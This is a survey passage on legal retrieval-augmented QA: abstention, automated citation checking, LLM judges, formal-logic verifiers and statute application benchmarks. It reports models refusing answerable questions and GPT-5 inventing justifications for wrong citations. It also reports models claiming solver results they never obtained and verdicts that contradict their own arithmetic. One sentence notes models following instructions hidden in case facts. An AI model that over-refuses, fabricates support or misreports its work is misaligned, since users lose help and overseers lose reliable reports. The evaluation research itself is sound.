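These comparisons may be unfair to Trust-Align because DeclineCraft accepts answers from the model's memory, while Trust-Align trains a model to refuse whenever the documents lack the answer. A system restricted to official texts should also refuse in that case.

By a rough estimate from the search results, the rule justifies at most about one in six of Trust-Align 7B's refusals on answerable questions. The search missed the intended passage for 63 of the 700 answerable questions (9%). Even if the model declined all 63 and was right each time, the other 338 of its 401 refusals would be on questions whose answer was in the prompt. The true share could be somewhat higher if some passages need background knowledge that a strict reader would not allow, or lower if other passages contained the same fact as a missed one.

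Gemini 2.5 Flash made the same kind of error on a question about which creature would scare off a cave spider. The top passage stated that cave spiders are afraid of armadillos, but the model replied that the context did not contain the answer.

The strict-prompt experiment from *RefusalBench*, mentioned earlier, offers a second check. The benchmark starts with questions that every leading model in its tests answered correctly, then alters the questions or passages so that the questions can't be answered. Models must either answer or give a code for the reason they can't. Evaluators count false refusals separately from missed ones, and they don't count a refusal as correct if its code is wrong.

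On DeclineCraft, models given this prompt and only the top search result declined 93% to 99% of the unanswerable questions and 33% to 78% of the answerable ones. Many of the refusals of answerable questions were proper, because the top result was the intended passage for only 46% of those questions. A model that declined exactly the other 54% would have followed the rule perfectly. At the 78% rate, a model declined at least 24% of the answerable questions despite having the intended passage. A model that declined only 33% must have answered some questions without that passage, either from memory or from another text with the same fact.

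A developer can find the cause of each refusal in a test by recording whether the supporting passage was in the prompt. If the passage was missing, the search needs improvement; otherwise, the fault is in the prompt or the training.

### From one field to another

Abstention does not always carry over to new material. Luo and colleagues cite earlier work in which instruction tuning failed to generalise abstention across fields, and the TriviaQA selector scored worse on NQ than it would have by abstaining on every question. By contrast, after training on the payphone question, Li and Gu's four-billion-parameter model abstained more often on flawed history questions, and its abstention rate on graduate-level science nearly tripled to 72.5%. Spotting a missing premise may be a skill that transfers between fields, while the estimated probability that an answer is correct depends on the field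 where it was measured. A developer who moves a selector from case law to drug standards should therefore recalibrate it with questions about drugs.

Training a model for use without documents could also interfere with its use alongside them. The K2 Team, which develops open language models, describes its abstention data in *K2-Horizon* (2026). A language model wrote questions from public passages, including sections of regulations, and a program checked the answers against the passages. A reviewing model then changed an answer to "I don't know" if it depended on a particular source or time, as with answers about regulatory records that lack a clear date or version.

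That is sensible for a chatbot that works from memory, since the regulation may have changed. But a system with a closed corpus is built to answer these questions. A model might learn to decline any question about the current text of a rule, even when the dated clause is in its prompt. A developer could test for this by asking about the permit deadline with and without clauses 1 and 2 in the prompt. The model should decline only when the clauses are missing.

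## Checking citations after the answer is written

A model that abstains when it should can still cite the wrong page or misquote a source when it answers, so someone has to check the finished text. Each citation needs several checks because different parts of it can be wrong.

| Check | Example of an error | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| The source exists | "446 Cal. Rptr. 4th 183", from a series of law reports that does not exist | Lookup |
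| The name and number match | "Boone v. Vinson, 15 F.3d 1338", when that number belongs to *Cinel v. Connick* | Lookup |
| The pinpoint is right | Page 511 cited for a point on page 514 | Text search for a quotation, otherwise reading |
| The quotation is verbatim | "resides within those exclusions" for "falls within those carve-outs" | Text search |
| The source supports the claim | Clause 2, on in-patients, cited for a prisoner's deadline | Reading |
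| The source is still valid | A decision that a later court overruled | Lookup in a citator, then reading if only part of it was overruled |

The checks run roughly from easy to hard for a person with a good library, and a citation can pass several before it fails one. For example, Verma reproduces a real court filing that correctly names *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg* and its place in the law reports, but the filing also quotes a sentence that is not in the opinion.

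Lookups and text searches are easier for a system with a closed corpus, because it holds every document it may cite. A checker for court filings, by contrast, has to search outside databases, and a language model's memory can't replace them. *LegalCiteBench* (2026) tested 21 models on finding or completing case citations without any sources, and even the strongest scored below 7 out of 100.

### How often models invent citations

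Liu and colleagues collected court filings with invented citations and worked backwards to 92 prompts that might have produced them. They gave the prompts to eight models that had each been the default in the free version of ChatGPT at some point between late 2023 and late 2025. The models produced more than 8,000 case citations, which the researchers looked up in Westlaw and CourtListener, a free database of American court opinions.

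About 25% of the citations from the GPT-3.5 models were false: either no such case existed or the number belonged to a different case. The rate fell to 1.23% for the best GPT-4o release (mid-2024), then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1. These figures cover only the first two checks, so they exclude citations to real cases that do not establish what they are cited for.

Checking also became more work because newer models put more citations in each document and chose less familiar cases. Other courts had cited the typical case chosen by GPT-3.5 more than 500 times, compared with 105 times for one GPT-4o release. Courts have punished lawyers for filings that contain AI hallucinations, yet the number of such filings keeps rising. A public tracker cited in *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) lists 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026.

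### Can an agent find the errors?

To test automatic checking, Liu and colleagues assembled 1,300 short texts with 4,499 citations. An error appeared in 1,107 of those citations. They took 1,000 of the texts from federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before ChatGPT was released, and planted errors of five types in half of them. The other 300 were statements of a case's main holding that language models had written for an earlier study. The researchers checked these by hand and found 42 correct.

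The test set contained 390 texts. GPT-5 worked as an agent that could look up citations in CourtListener, search inside opinions and search the web, with a limit of 30 steps per text. It kept a running list of citations it had found correct, found wrong or not yet settled.

The summary of the study gives GPT-5 a recall of 84.4% and an F1 of 55.0%. It would be easy to read the first figure as accuracy, but recall counts only the planted errors that the checker found. Precision, the share of its flags that were right, follows from the other two. With *P* for precision and *R* for recall,

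$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}\quad\Rightarrow\quad P=\frac{F_1R}{2R-F_1}=\frac{0.550\times0.844}{1.688-0.550}\approx0.41$$

The full results confirm this. GPT-5's precision was 40.8%, so about six in ten of its flags were false alarms. A flagged stretch of text counts as correct if it contains a planted error or lies inside one.

| | GPT-5 agent | Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | Gemini 2.5 Flash agent |
|---|---|---|---|
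| Precision | 40.8% | 76.1% | 16.9% |
| Recall, all errors | 84.4% | 62.8% | 66.9% |
| F1 | 55.0% | 68.8% | 27.0% |
| Recall: invented citation | 100% | 93.5% | 100% |
| Recall: wrong case name | 100% | 83.8% | 100% |
| Recall: wrong page | 52.8% | 3.6% | 18.9% |
| Recall: altered quotation | 95.2% | 71.7% | 78.6% |
| Recall: misstated content | 83.2% | 66.4% | 60.3% |

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had the best F1 although it found almost none of the wrong page numbers. Five of the six systems tested did worst on page numbers, although Liu and colleagues call misstated content the hardest type of error. They do not report precision by error type, because the checkers flagged text without naming the kind of error. The 100% for invented citations therefore means only that GPT-5 missed none of them, and a citation it calls invented may still be real.

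Without tools, GPT-5 found only 58.2% of the errors, and its precision was 36.9%. The search tools helped it find errors much more than avoid false alarms. More than a third of the errors the agent missed were in texts where it ran out of steps, often after repeating a lookup that had already failed. Half of the texts contained two citations or fewer, while the longest brief the researchers collected had over 1,000. The agent also found more than ten mistakes by the lawyers who wrote the original briefs, such as citing volume 216 instead of volume 276.

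### When almost every citation is correct

Nearly a quarter of the citations in this test were wrong. A careful lawyer's brief might contain one wrong citation in a hundred, and precision falls as errors become rarer. If *q* is the share of citations that are wrong, *R* the recall and *f* the share of correct citations that the checker flags, then

$$P=\frac{qR}{qR+(1-q)f}$$

The results of Liu and colleagues give a rough estimate of *f*. The recall figures imply that the test texts contained 314 errors, of which GPT-5 found 265. At a precision of 40.8%, it also raised about 385 false alarms. If the test texts had the same average number of citations as texts in the whole collection, about 1,036 citations were correct. That gives 37 false alarms for every 100 correct citations, though more than one may concern the same citation.

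Verma measured false alarms for each citation directly. The study gave 14 set-ups of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google a paragraph from a court opinion or brief and the source it cited, and tested whether they could identify if the source supported the paragraph. When Verma swapped in an unrelated case, the models detected the error 93% to 100% of the time. When Verma changed only the page number, so that the models received a different page of the right case, they detected 37% to 61% of the errors in opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs.

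The table applies both sets of results to a filing with 100 citations, one of which is wrong. The rows on wrong pages use Verma's figures for court opinions.

| Checker | Chance of finding the error | Expected false alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 agent, any error | 84% | 37 | 2% |
| Claude Code, any error | 63% | 6 | 10% |
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning, wrong page | 60% | 13 | 4% |
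| The same with a stricter prompt | 73% | 19 | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, wrong page | 37% | 4 | 8% |
| The same with a stricter prompt | 52% | 5 | 9% |

With the GPT-5 agent, a lawyer would have to recheck more than a third of the filing's citations. Opus 4.6 would flag only a few, but it would miss the one with the wrong page more than half the time. Either could still save work for someone who would otherwise check all 100, as long as they don't treat unflagged citations as verified. The true false-alarm rates may be somewhat lower, because legal analysts agreed with Verma's labels only 84% to 88% of the time.

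The stricter prompt told models to look for the quoted words on the page and not to accept a page just because it was on topic. Every model found more wrong pages with this prompt but also flagged more correct citations. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, false alarms on court opinions rose from 12% to 36%.

An ordinary text search would have caught many of the errors that the models missed. In one example, a brief quotes a decision about Donald Trump's Atlantic City casino to support the point that statements "must be analyzed in context". Verma changed the page from 364 to 371, which is about competition between casinos. GPT-5 accepted the citation and wrote that the page "explicitly says" something similar, but the words it gave are not on that page. It invented a justification like this for about two thirds of the wrong pages it accepted. When the citation included a quotation, the quoted words were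 missing from the page 92% of the time. A developer can therefore run a text search first and use the model only for checks that require reading.

### Judging support claim by claim

Most checkers handle the part that requires reading by splitting the answer into claims and comparing each with its source. This makes them less likely to miss an invented claim that shares a sentence with a well-supported one. Splitting can also introduce errors. "If you were an in-patient on the date of the notice, the 28 days run from your discharge" is true under the permit regulation, but a program might shorten it to "the 28 days run from your discharge", which is false for anyone who wasn't an in-patient on that date.

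Either an entailment model or a language-model judge makes the comparison. Gao and colleagues' citation scores use an entailment model. Entailment models are usually small. A judge is a general language model with a prompt, so it can follow instructions about what counts as support and explain its verdict, but it takes more compute to run.

The choice of checker can change the result a great deal. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (Goo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares five checkers on the same answers to scientific questions. The checkers marked from about 3% to about 18% of the citations as unsupported. They also made very different errors on 208 pairs of claims and passages labeled by humans.

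| Checker | False-support rate | Supported claims rejected |
|---|---|---|
| AttrScore-3B, a small model trained to judge citations | 46% | 10% |
| The judge from OpenScholar, a research agent | 8% | 50% |
| GPT-4o as judge | 8% | 54% |
| RAGAS, a toolkit for testing RAG systems | 4% | 70% |
| DeBERTa, an entailment model | 3% | 75% |

Much of the difference comes from where each checker draws the line. AttrScore, GPT-4o and DeBERTa also gave scores, and all three ranked a supported claim above an unsupported one about 87% to 90% of the time. A developer can therefore choose a threshold instead of accepting the default. Goo and colleagues do this with *n* citations that people have labelled as unsupported. They sort the checker's scores for these from lowest to highest and take the score at position

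$$k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$$

as the threshold, where α is the share of unsupported citations they are willing to miss. With 99 labelled citations and α at 0.1, *k* is 90. If the checker flags everything that scores no higher than the 90th, it has at least a 90% chance of catching a new unsupported citation.

This guarantee holds only if the new errors resemble the labelled ones. A threshold set on citations to unrelated cases would guarantee nothing about citations to the wrong page of the right case. The guarantee also doesn't limit false alarms, so a poor checker can meet the target by flagging almost everything.

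### Judges that share the writer's errors

A judge is most useful when its mistakes are independent of the writer's. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) used one model's answers as the answer key for grading other models. This judge passed wrong answers when it had made the same mistake, so it overrated weaker models, especially those from the same company.

Adding more judges helps less than their number suggests, because their errors are correlated. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. By the usual formula, those ten provide about as much evidence as 10/(1 + 9 × 0.21), or about 3.5, independent judges. The correlation was stronger among the most accurate models, even when they came from different companies. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language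 models and another kind of judge, called a decision model, also tended to be wrong on the same cases.

Such judges can still agree well with people. In *Verified Misguidance* (2026), GPT-4o-mini classified citations on five dimensions, and its agreement with the majority of three human annotators was between 0.79 and 0.88, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But judges with high average agreement can make the same mistakes on hard cases. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to measure each judge's accuracy and find the mistakes they share.

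A citation judge is given the source, so it should depend less on memory than a judge that grades from its own answers. It can still misread sources in the same way as the model that wrote the answer. All three model families in Verma's test often accepted a page because it was on the right topic, so a vote among them might not remove that error.

### Rules in formal logic

A checker can replace some reading with calculation if someone first rewrites the rules in formal logic. For the permit regulation, let *n* be the date of the notice, *d* the date of discharge and *D* the deadline:

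$$\neg\,\text{inpatient}\Rightarrow D=n+28\qquad\qquad \text{inpatient}\Rightarrow D=d+28$$

A solver is a program that checks whether a set of logical statements can all be true together. It receives the rules, the user's facts and a claim from the answer. For the hospital patient, the rules and facts imply that 17 April is right and 31 March is wrong. If the user had not mentioned a hospital, 31 March could be right or wrong, and the solver could give an example of each. This shows that a fact is missing, which comparing the claim with clause 1 alone would not.

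*A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, describes and tests a checker of this kind that Amazon sells. A language model translates a company's policy into rules in advance. When a chatbot answers a question, three language models each translate the answer, and by default the checker approves the answer only if the translations agree and the solver proves the claim.

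An and colleagues report that their checker had a "soundness" of 99.4% on 1,689 decisions, meaning that 99.4% of the decisions were not wrong approvals. A checker that approved nothing would score 100% on this measure. Their checker wrongly approved 10 of 558 faulty answers and approved only 169 of 1,131 correct ones.

| Checker | False-support rate | Correct answers approved | Approvals that were right |
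|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, three translations | 1.8% | 14.9% | 94.4% |
| Logic, one translation | 4.8% | 28.0% | 92.2% |
| Three language-model judges, unanimous | 5.4% | 32.4% | 92.4% |
| One judge with extended thinking | 8.8% | 55.0% | 92.7% |
| MiniCheck, a fact-checking model | 34.9% | 84.4% | 83.0% |

With one translation, the logic checker did about as well as the three judges, so much of its low error rate seems to come from requiring multiple translations to agree. These rules were also unedited. For an airline's refund policy, several hours of human correction raised the share of correct answers approved from 25% to 45.5% and reduced wrong approvals from two to none. But that test had only 62 cases, and the editors had already used some of them while correcting the rules.

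The solver's proof is reliable only if the translation is accurate. The airline's policy denies refunds to passengers who did not travel on a flight that operated, then lists exceptions in a later section. The translation turned the first statement into a rule without exceptions, so the checker rejected a correct answer about a passenger whom the airline had refused to let board. A bad translation can also make the checker accept a wrong answer, which is more dangerous. If a translation of the permit regulation left out clause 2, for example, the solver would prove that the hospital patient's deadline was 31 March.

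*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) describes a way to look for such errors without a correct translation to compare against. A model translated a rule into logic, then back into English, then into logic again, and a solver compared the two logical versions. On 227 Texas traffic and wildlife rules, the versions matched for 45% to 67%, depending on the model and the set of rules. Repairing the step that had failed raised this to between 79% and 95%. The rules that still didn't match after repair often had exceptions, nested conditions or limits that depended on another fact. A match doesn't guarantee that the first translation is correct, because if it drops a condition, the English version will lack that condition too and the second translation will agree with the first.

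Translations can also add things that are not in the original text. In *Know Your Limits*, Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026) had models translate clauses from confidentiality agreements, and the translation of one clause about returning materials added obligations. Some models also reported a verdict as if they had run the solver, but the real solver returned a different one. This happened in 15% of cases for the best of five models and 53% for the worst, so a program, not the model, should run the solver.

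Even with a perfect translation into logic, a solver would reject some claims that lawyers accept. Wang and colleagues relabelled 400 examples by strict logic, and 89 that had counted as supported or contradicted became neutral. One clause covers all information "regardless of the way or form in which it is disclosed". A lawyer would read that as including speech, but a solver needs an added premise that speech is a form of disclosure. Someone with legal knowledge has to decide whether to add it.

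### Access to the texts

The agents tested by Liu and colleagues had trouble with page numbers, partly because free databases often lack the official ones, which come from commercial publishers' editions. Of the opinions the agents retrieved, 19.9% had no page numbers or no usable text. In one case, GPT-5 found both quotations from a Supreme Court decision in CourtListener's copy but could not confirm the page, and it rightly left the question open.

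The free databases also have gaps. About 10% of the citations in the original briefs were missing from CourtListener, mostly because they used Westlaw's or Lexis's own numbering. The test texts included 132 such citations, all correct. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66% of them as errors, GPT-5 25% and Claude Code 11%. GPT-5 confirmed one unpublished decision by finding a federal court document that cited it. Claude Code often searched for the opinion itself, which can confirm what the case says but not its Westlaw number.

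A missing entry proves that a case is invented only if the database is complete. Naboulsi checked 40,840 citations from language models against five databases and, for this reason, recorded legal citations missing from CourtListener as unverifiable rather than fabricated. Across law, science and medicine, 35.4% of the citations were recorded as unverifiable.

CourtListener also doesn't show whether a decision is still good law, so that last check usually requires a commercial citator. The US federal courts' own system charges by the page, and commercial services can charge up to $100 for a search. In Canada, the non-profit CanLII provides free access to judgments from every court, with generally complete coverage since 2001. A Canadian tribunal could therefore expect a person without a lawyer to verify with "a simple search on CanLII" that a case exists.

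## Errors that remain when the right text is supplied

Free access to a judgment lets a checker find it, but both the checker and the model that wrote the answer must still read it correctly. *Fine-grained Claim-level RAG Benchmark for Law* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) measures how much search and reading each contribute to a system's errors. GPT-4 wrote 317 questions with reference answers, in English on the EU's data protection regulation (GDPR) and in French on Luxembourg's civil code, and a legal expert checked them. The researchers then paired two search methods with four language models and split every answer into claims.

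With keyword search, the passages contained 86.1% of the facts in the GDPR reference answers, and GPT-5 used 86.6% of those facts, so search and reading each lost about one fact in seven. On the civil code, search lost about one in eleven and reading about one in eight. GPT-5 used a larger share of the facts it received than the older GPT-4o did in all four comparisons, but only by 1.5 to 6.1 percentage points.

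About half of GPT-5's claims about the GDPR counted as wrong, although relevant passages supported nearly all of those. Das and colleagues conclude that models mostly misinterpret or over-generalise relevant passages, but this does not quite follow, because a claim counts as wrong whenever the reference answer does not support it. For example, if the reference answer gave only the deadline for a permit, a correct statement of the permit's price would count as wrong. The program that classified the claims was also unreliable. It found only one of the seven GDPR claims that the expert labelled as contradictions, and it wrongly labelled about 37 others as contradictions.

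### Contradicted claims and absent claims

Demir and Canbaz removed search from the task. Their benchmark, PARCEL, imitates the short descriptions that lawyers put in brackets after a citation to explain what the court held. They took 180 examples from real briefs and had a language model write 849 similar claims about 85 decisions that New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, issued in 2024 and 2025. Altering these claims produced 1,698 that the opinion contradicts and 849 that it neither supports nor contradicts, bringing the total to 3,396. Seven models received a whole opinion with one claim at a time and labelled the claim supported, refuted or not found.

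For someone relying on a checker, the most dangerous mistake is a false "supported". If *y* is the correct label and *ŷ* is the checker's, then

$$\text{false-support rate}=P\big(\hat y=\text{supported}\mid y\in\{\text{refuted},\ \text{not found}\}\big)$$

The table also gives the rate separately for contradicted and absent claims.

| Model | Accuracy | False-support rate | Contradicted claims only | Absent claims only |
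|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97% | 3.5% | 3.4% | 3.7% |
| GLM-4.7 | 94% | 4.0% | 1.2% | 9.6% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 95% | 4.4% | 2.4% | 8.3% |
| Qwen3 235B | 93% | 6.2% | 3.0% | 12.6% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 90% | 9.0% | 6.7% | 13.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 10.0% | 9.1% | 11.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81% | 19.2% | 4.4% | 48.8% |

On average, the models marked 15.4% of absent claims as supported, but only 4.3% of contradicted ones. Llama accounts for much of the gap. Without it, the average falls to 9.9% for absent claims and stays at 4.3% for contradicted ones. Models also marked 5.4% of absent claims as refuted, the mistake that the checking prompt in *LLMpedia* is meant to prevent.

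Unsupported claims are harder for a model to detect than contradicted ones, because no single sentence in the text shows that a claim is unsupported. If a claim describes a conviction as reversed, a model can compare it with the sentence in which the court affirmed. To reject an invented filing date, it has to check the entire opinion. *AbsenceBench* (2025) tested a harder version of this task, in which models had to identify what had been removed from a text. They did poorly, and did worse when less was missing. They did substantially better when a placeholder marked each gap. The proposed explanation is that attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs the tokens in its input, has trouble representing something that isn't there.

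Accuracy also depended on how a claim had been altered. Models correctly labelled 97% of claims with an altered condition and 96% of those with a reversed outcome, but only 86% of those that attributed the majority's holding to a dissent or vice versa. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-OSS scored 77% on these swaps, while GLM-4.7 scored 98%. To detect a swap, a model has to track which judge wrote a passage, and the judge's name may appear many pages earlier. Developers could make this easier by labelling every passage with its author and whether it belongs to the majority opinion.

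The hardest claims named a real-sounding precedent that the opinion never mentions. The models averaged 72% accuracy on these claims, with scores from 24% for Llama to 95% for Gemini 3 Flash. A program could catch many of them by searching the opinion for the precedent's name.

Newer models seem to make fewer errors of both kinds. From Gemini 2.5 Flash to Gemini 3 Flash, the false-support rate fell from 9.1% to 3.4% on contradicted claims and from 11.7% to 3.7% on absent ones. Accuracy on swaps between majority and dissent rose from 77% to 86%. However, Gemini 3 Flash had an advantage because it also extracted the example claims from the briefs, so the test claims may resemble its own writing.

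### What the hardest claims have in common

Demir and Canbaz read the 27 claims that at least six of the seven models got wrong. Models repeatedly accepted claims that are legally accurate but missing from the opinion. For example, the opinion in the case discussed earlier upholds a finding that the defendant violated section 600(2)(a) of the Vehicle and Traffic Law. Models often marked the claim about "leaving the scene of a personal injury accident" as supported, apparently because they had learned in training what the section covers.

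At least one of the seven models was right on all but 8 of the 3,396 claims, and Demir and Canbaz suggest combining models, for example by majority vote. Judging by their figures, a simple vote looks unpromising because the weaker models would sometimes outvote the best one. At least four models were wrong on 158 claims, so a vote could fail on up to 4.7% of the claims, whereas Gemini 3 Flash alone failed on about 3%.

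A system that accepted a claim only when all seven models marked it as supported would be safer. It would let through at most 8 of the 2,547 unsupported claims, but it would also reject at least 11% of the supported claims, because Llama alone rejects that many. A person would have to check those.

### Memory against the supplied text

*Memory vs. Context?* (2026) defines a context-memory conflict as a contradiction between the supplied text and the model's parametric knowledge. Early experiments disagreed about which one models follow. In one, models kept their own answer about 47% of the time, and in another they followed the text about 96% of the time. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, attributes the difference to how the researchers made the false texts. The first team replaced a name but kept the rest of the passage, which still fitted the original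 name and so left clues that something was wrong. The second team used newly written, coherent passages. A developer who tests a system by editing the number of days in a regulation should therefore change every clause that mentions that number.

Jeripity Venkata then gave five models 450 factual questions, mostly about films and other creative works, each paired with one sentence stating a false answer. The last two columns come from 100 of these questions. Each figure is the share of answers that followed the false sentence.

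| Model | Sentence alone | After answering from memory | Told to use only the document | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 100% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 100% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 100% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 100% | 70.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 100% | 50.6% |

The instruction made the largest difference, which is encouraging for systems that tell their model to use only the documents. The second column shows a risk for chatbots that answer before searching. After Claude and GPT-5.5 had given their own answer, they followed the sentence that contradicted it about 95% of the time for the least-known third of the topics, but only about 71% of the time for the best-known third. Models would probably treat a time limit that stood for decades and changed last year like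 a well-known fact, so it is safer to search before the model's first reply.

These sentences stated the answer outright, and real documents are less direct. *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) used longer passages and multiple-choice questions. All six models did worse when a passage contradicted what they had learned in training, even when instructed to rely on the passage alone. GPT-5.2, the newest, had the widest gap, scoring about 31 points lower on absurd passages than on those that matched its training. One absurd passage attributed the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, to a dance party. An amended statute is far more plausible than that, so the gap for real law may be smaller. Changing the strength of the instructions raised or lowered the scores, but the models still did worse on contradictory passages.

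Researchers have tried to resolve the conflict between memory and the supplied text inside the model, because some of its components, called attention heads, seem to favour one and some the other. According to *Memory vs. Context?*, later work found that heads can switch roles when the degree of conflict changes slightly, so adjusting a single head may not work reliably.

In *Reasoners or Translators?*, Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues (2026) ran a more realistic test using tax law. They gave models the full statutes, then changed numbers such as rates and thresholds. The models either judged whether a statement about a case was true or calculated the exact tax.

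| Model | True or false, original rules | True or false, changed rules | Exact tax, original rules | Exact tax, changed rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80% | 81% | 10% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98% | 85% | 70% | 66% |
| GPT-5 | 98% | 85% | 80% | 77% |
| GPT-5.2 | 96% | 83% | 73% | 68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99% | 84% | 81% | 75% |

Kordjamshidi and colleagues attribute the drops to memorised test questions. In a separate quiz, Gemini 3 Pro was very good at telling the original wording of the questions from paraphrases, while GPT-4o was not. But a model that recited memorised answers should fail badly at calculating tax under new rates, and scores on that task fell by only three to six points. On the true-or-false questions, the four strong models all ended up between 83% and 85%, which may point to a flaw in some of the altered questions. The results suggest that current models mostly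 use the numbers they are given. Their improvement over GPT-4o in calculating tax is much larger than any effect of memory.

Following the text helps only if the text is correct. In the test of linked EU laws described earlier, Molfetta and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 70.5% of questions correctly from memory and 97.5% with the true documents. With subtly altered documents, it answered 14.0% correctly, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The smaller Llama 3.1 8B kept more of its accuracy, scoring 31.8% with the altered documents. A closed-corpus system depends on the model following the supplied text, so an error in the collection will probably appear in its answers.

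A model can also name a legal authority without depending on it. In *Cited but Not Consulted*, Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026) kept the facts of each case the same and replaced the named statute or precedent with an unrelated one. This changed verdicts much less than an instruction hidden in the case facts did, and models followed such instructions 73% to 96% of the time. The gap remained in larger models and in one built for legal reasoning. Some unchanged verdicts may be reasonable, since a model that recognises the right law from the facts has good reason to ignore an irrelevant citation. Still, a citation in the model's reasoning is weak evidence that the verdict came from the cited law.

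### Applying several rules at once

A model that accepts the supplied rule must still apply it to the user's situation. Servantez, Lawsky and colleagues (2026) tested this in *OpenExempt* using American bankruptcy law, which lets people protect some property from their creditors. An exemption might cover up to $4,450 of a car's value. Some exemptions exclude each other, and others let a person apply an unused allowance to different property. Which state's exemptions apply depends on where the person lived during the 730 days before filing.

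In one problem, a couple moved from Arizona to Wisconsin in September 2021 and filed for bankruptcy on 7 March 2024. The 730 days before the filing began on 8 March 2022, so Wisconsin was their home throughout that period. One of them spent 28 days in Arizona on a boating course soon after the move. This detail is a distraction, because a short course does not change where someone lives, and the stay ended before the period began.

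A program generated 9,765 such problems and calculated the answers. Thirteen models received the relevant statutes with each problem. On the hardest set, no model exceeded an F1 of 0.63 on any of the five tasks. On the task of choosing the best overall combination of exemptions, GPT-5's score fell from 0.93 on basic problems to 0.40 on advanced ones.

Strong models' scores usually fell only slightly when only one aspect of a task got harder. Increasing the number of possessions from two to eight lowered GPT-5's score on that task by just 0.03. Irrelevant facts had little effect on the three strongest models in simpler tasks, but lowered their scores when they had to work out the whole combination. The number of past homes was an exception. The models trained to reason at length were almost perfect with one home and slightly worse with two, but their scores fell by at least 0.145 when a fourth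 was added.

Giving a model the correct result of an earlier step usually helped, but four of the six reasoning models got worse at calculating the total value of unprotected property when they received the correct list of exemptions or their values. Servantez and colleagues suspect that training rewards these models for working through a problem from the beginning, so a partial solution disrupts them. Developers who split a legal question into steps should therefore test whether the split improves the final answer.

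Newer models were not consistently better in this test; the older o3, for example, often beat GPT-5. But all 13 models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may handle long calculations much better.

### Definitions, cross-references and versions

Some questions depend on a definition and need no arithmetic, such as whether someone counts as a taxpayer's dependent. On 172 such questions from the tax test, GPT-4o scored 85%, GPT-5 90%, GPT-5.2 86% and Gemini 3 Pro 92%. Models have improved much more slowly on these questions than on calculating tax. The four models' scores fell to between 76% and 81% when they translated the case into logic for a solver instead. On true-or-false questions that needed arithmetic, GPT-5 with the solver scored 95% whether or not the rules had changed. The comparison favours the solver, because it uses the same hand-written rules that produced the answer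 key.

There is less evidence on cross-references. OpenExempt removed references to outside provisions or copied the relevant text into the statute, so the models it tested never had to follow one. Molfetta and colleagues supplied both of the linked acts, and Gemini 2.5 Flash answered at least 95% of the questions correctly for each type of link, including repeals and corrections. A model can therefore work out how two acts interact when it has both and chooses from four answers, but this result does not show whether it would notice a reference in a long statute and realise that it matters.

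When several versions of a law exist, a model also has to decide which one governs the case. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Chinese civil judgments issued after a new Civil Code took effect in 2021. A score of 1 meant citing exactly the same provisions as the court, in the right versions. All nine models scored above 0.70 in cases under the new law and below 0.25 in cases under the old law. Yet in a separate quiz, the models correctly identified whether a provision was old or new at least 88% of the time.

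A hint about the law's application over time raised GPT-5.4's score on old-law cases from 0.24 to 0.42 at high reasoning effort. Without the hint, Claude Opus 4.6 stayed below 0.03 at every level of effort. Stronger general reasoning did not reliably help. The models answered without the text of the statutes, so supplying dated text might remove much of the problem. The result is still a reason not to give a model both versions of a statute and rely on it to pick the right one.

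### Counting time limits

Calculating a deadline combines several of these difficulties. Someone who claims unfair dismissal in the United Kingdom generally has three months "beginning with" the date the job ended, so a period that starts on 10 March ends on 9 June. Contacting the conciliation service Acas pauses this period. In *Time as Structure*, Zhyrko, Verberne and Han (2026) gave models the relevant statute, the conciliation rule and six employment judgments, one of which they tested under two statutes. They first removed every sentence that stated the deadline or whether the claim was late.

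GPT-5.4, the strongest model tested, correctly subtracted the one day in all seven answers but found the exact deadline in only three of the six cases where the researchers could calculate one. In two answers, its working showed that the claim was late, but its verdict was that the claim was in time. Across three GPT models, 6 of 21 answers contained this contradiction, always in the direction that would lead someone to miss a deadline. The models may have made this error because the required format put the verdict before the arithmetic. Using a program to compare the two dates could avoid it.

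The smaller models found no exact deadlines and never applied the conciliation pause correctly. They differ from the larger models more in size than in age, so this result does not establish whether newer models make fewer counting errors. Consistent answers can also be wrong. When GPT-5.4 answered six related questions about each case one at a time, it contradicted itself in four of the seven cases. Asking the questions together removed the contradictions, but the number of correct verdicts fell from five to four.

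The rules for counting a time limit are often in a different provision from the one that sets it. *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes two such rules in the German civil code. Under section 187, a period triggered by an event starts the day after the event, and under section 193, a deadline that falls on a weekend or public holiday moves to the next working day. A model given only the length of the period cannot calculate the deadline from the text.

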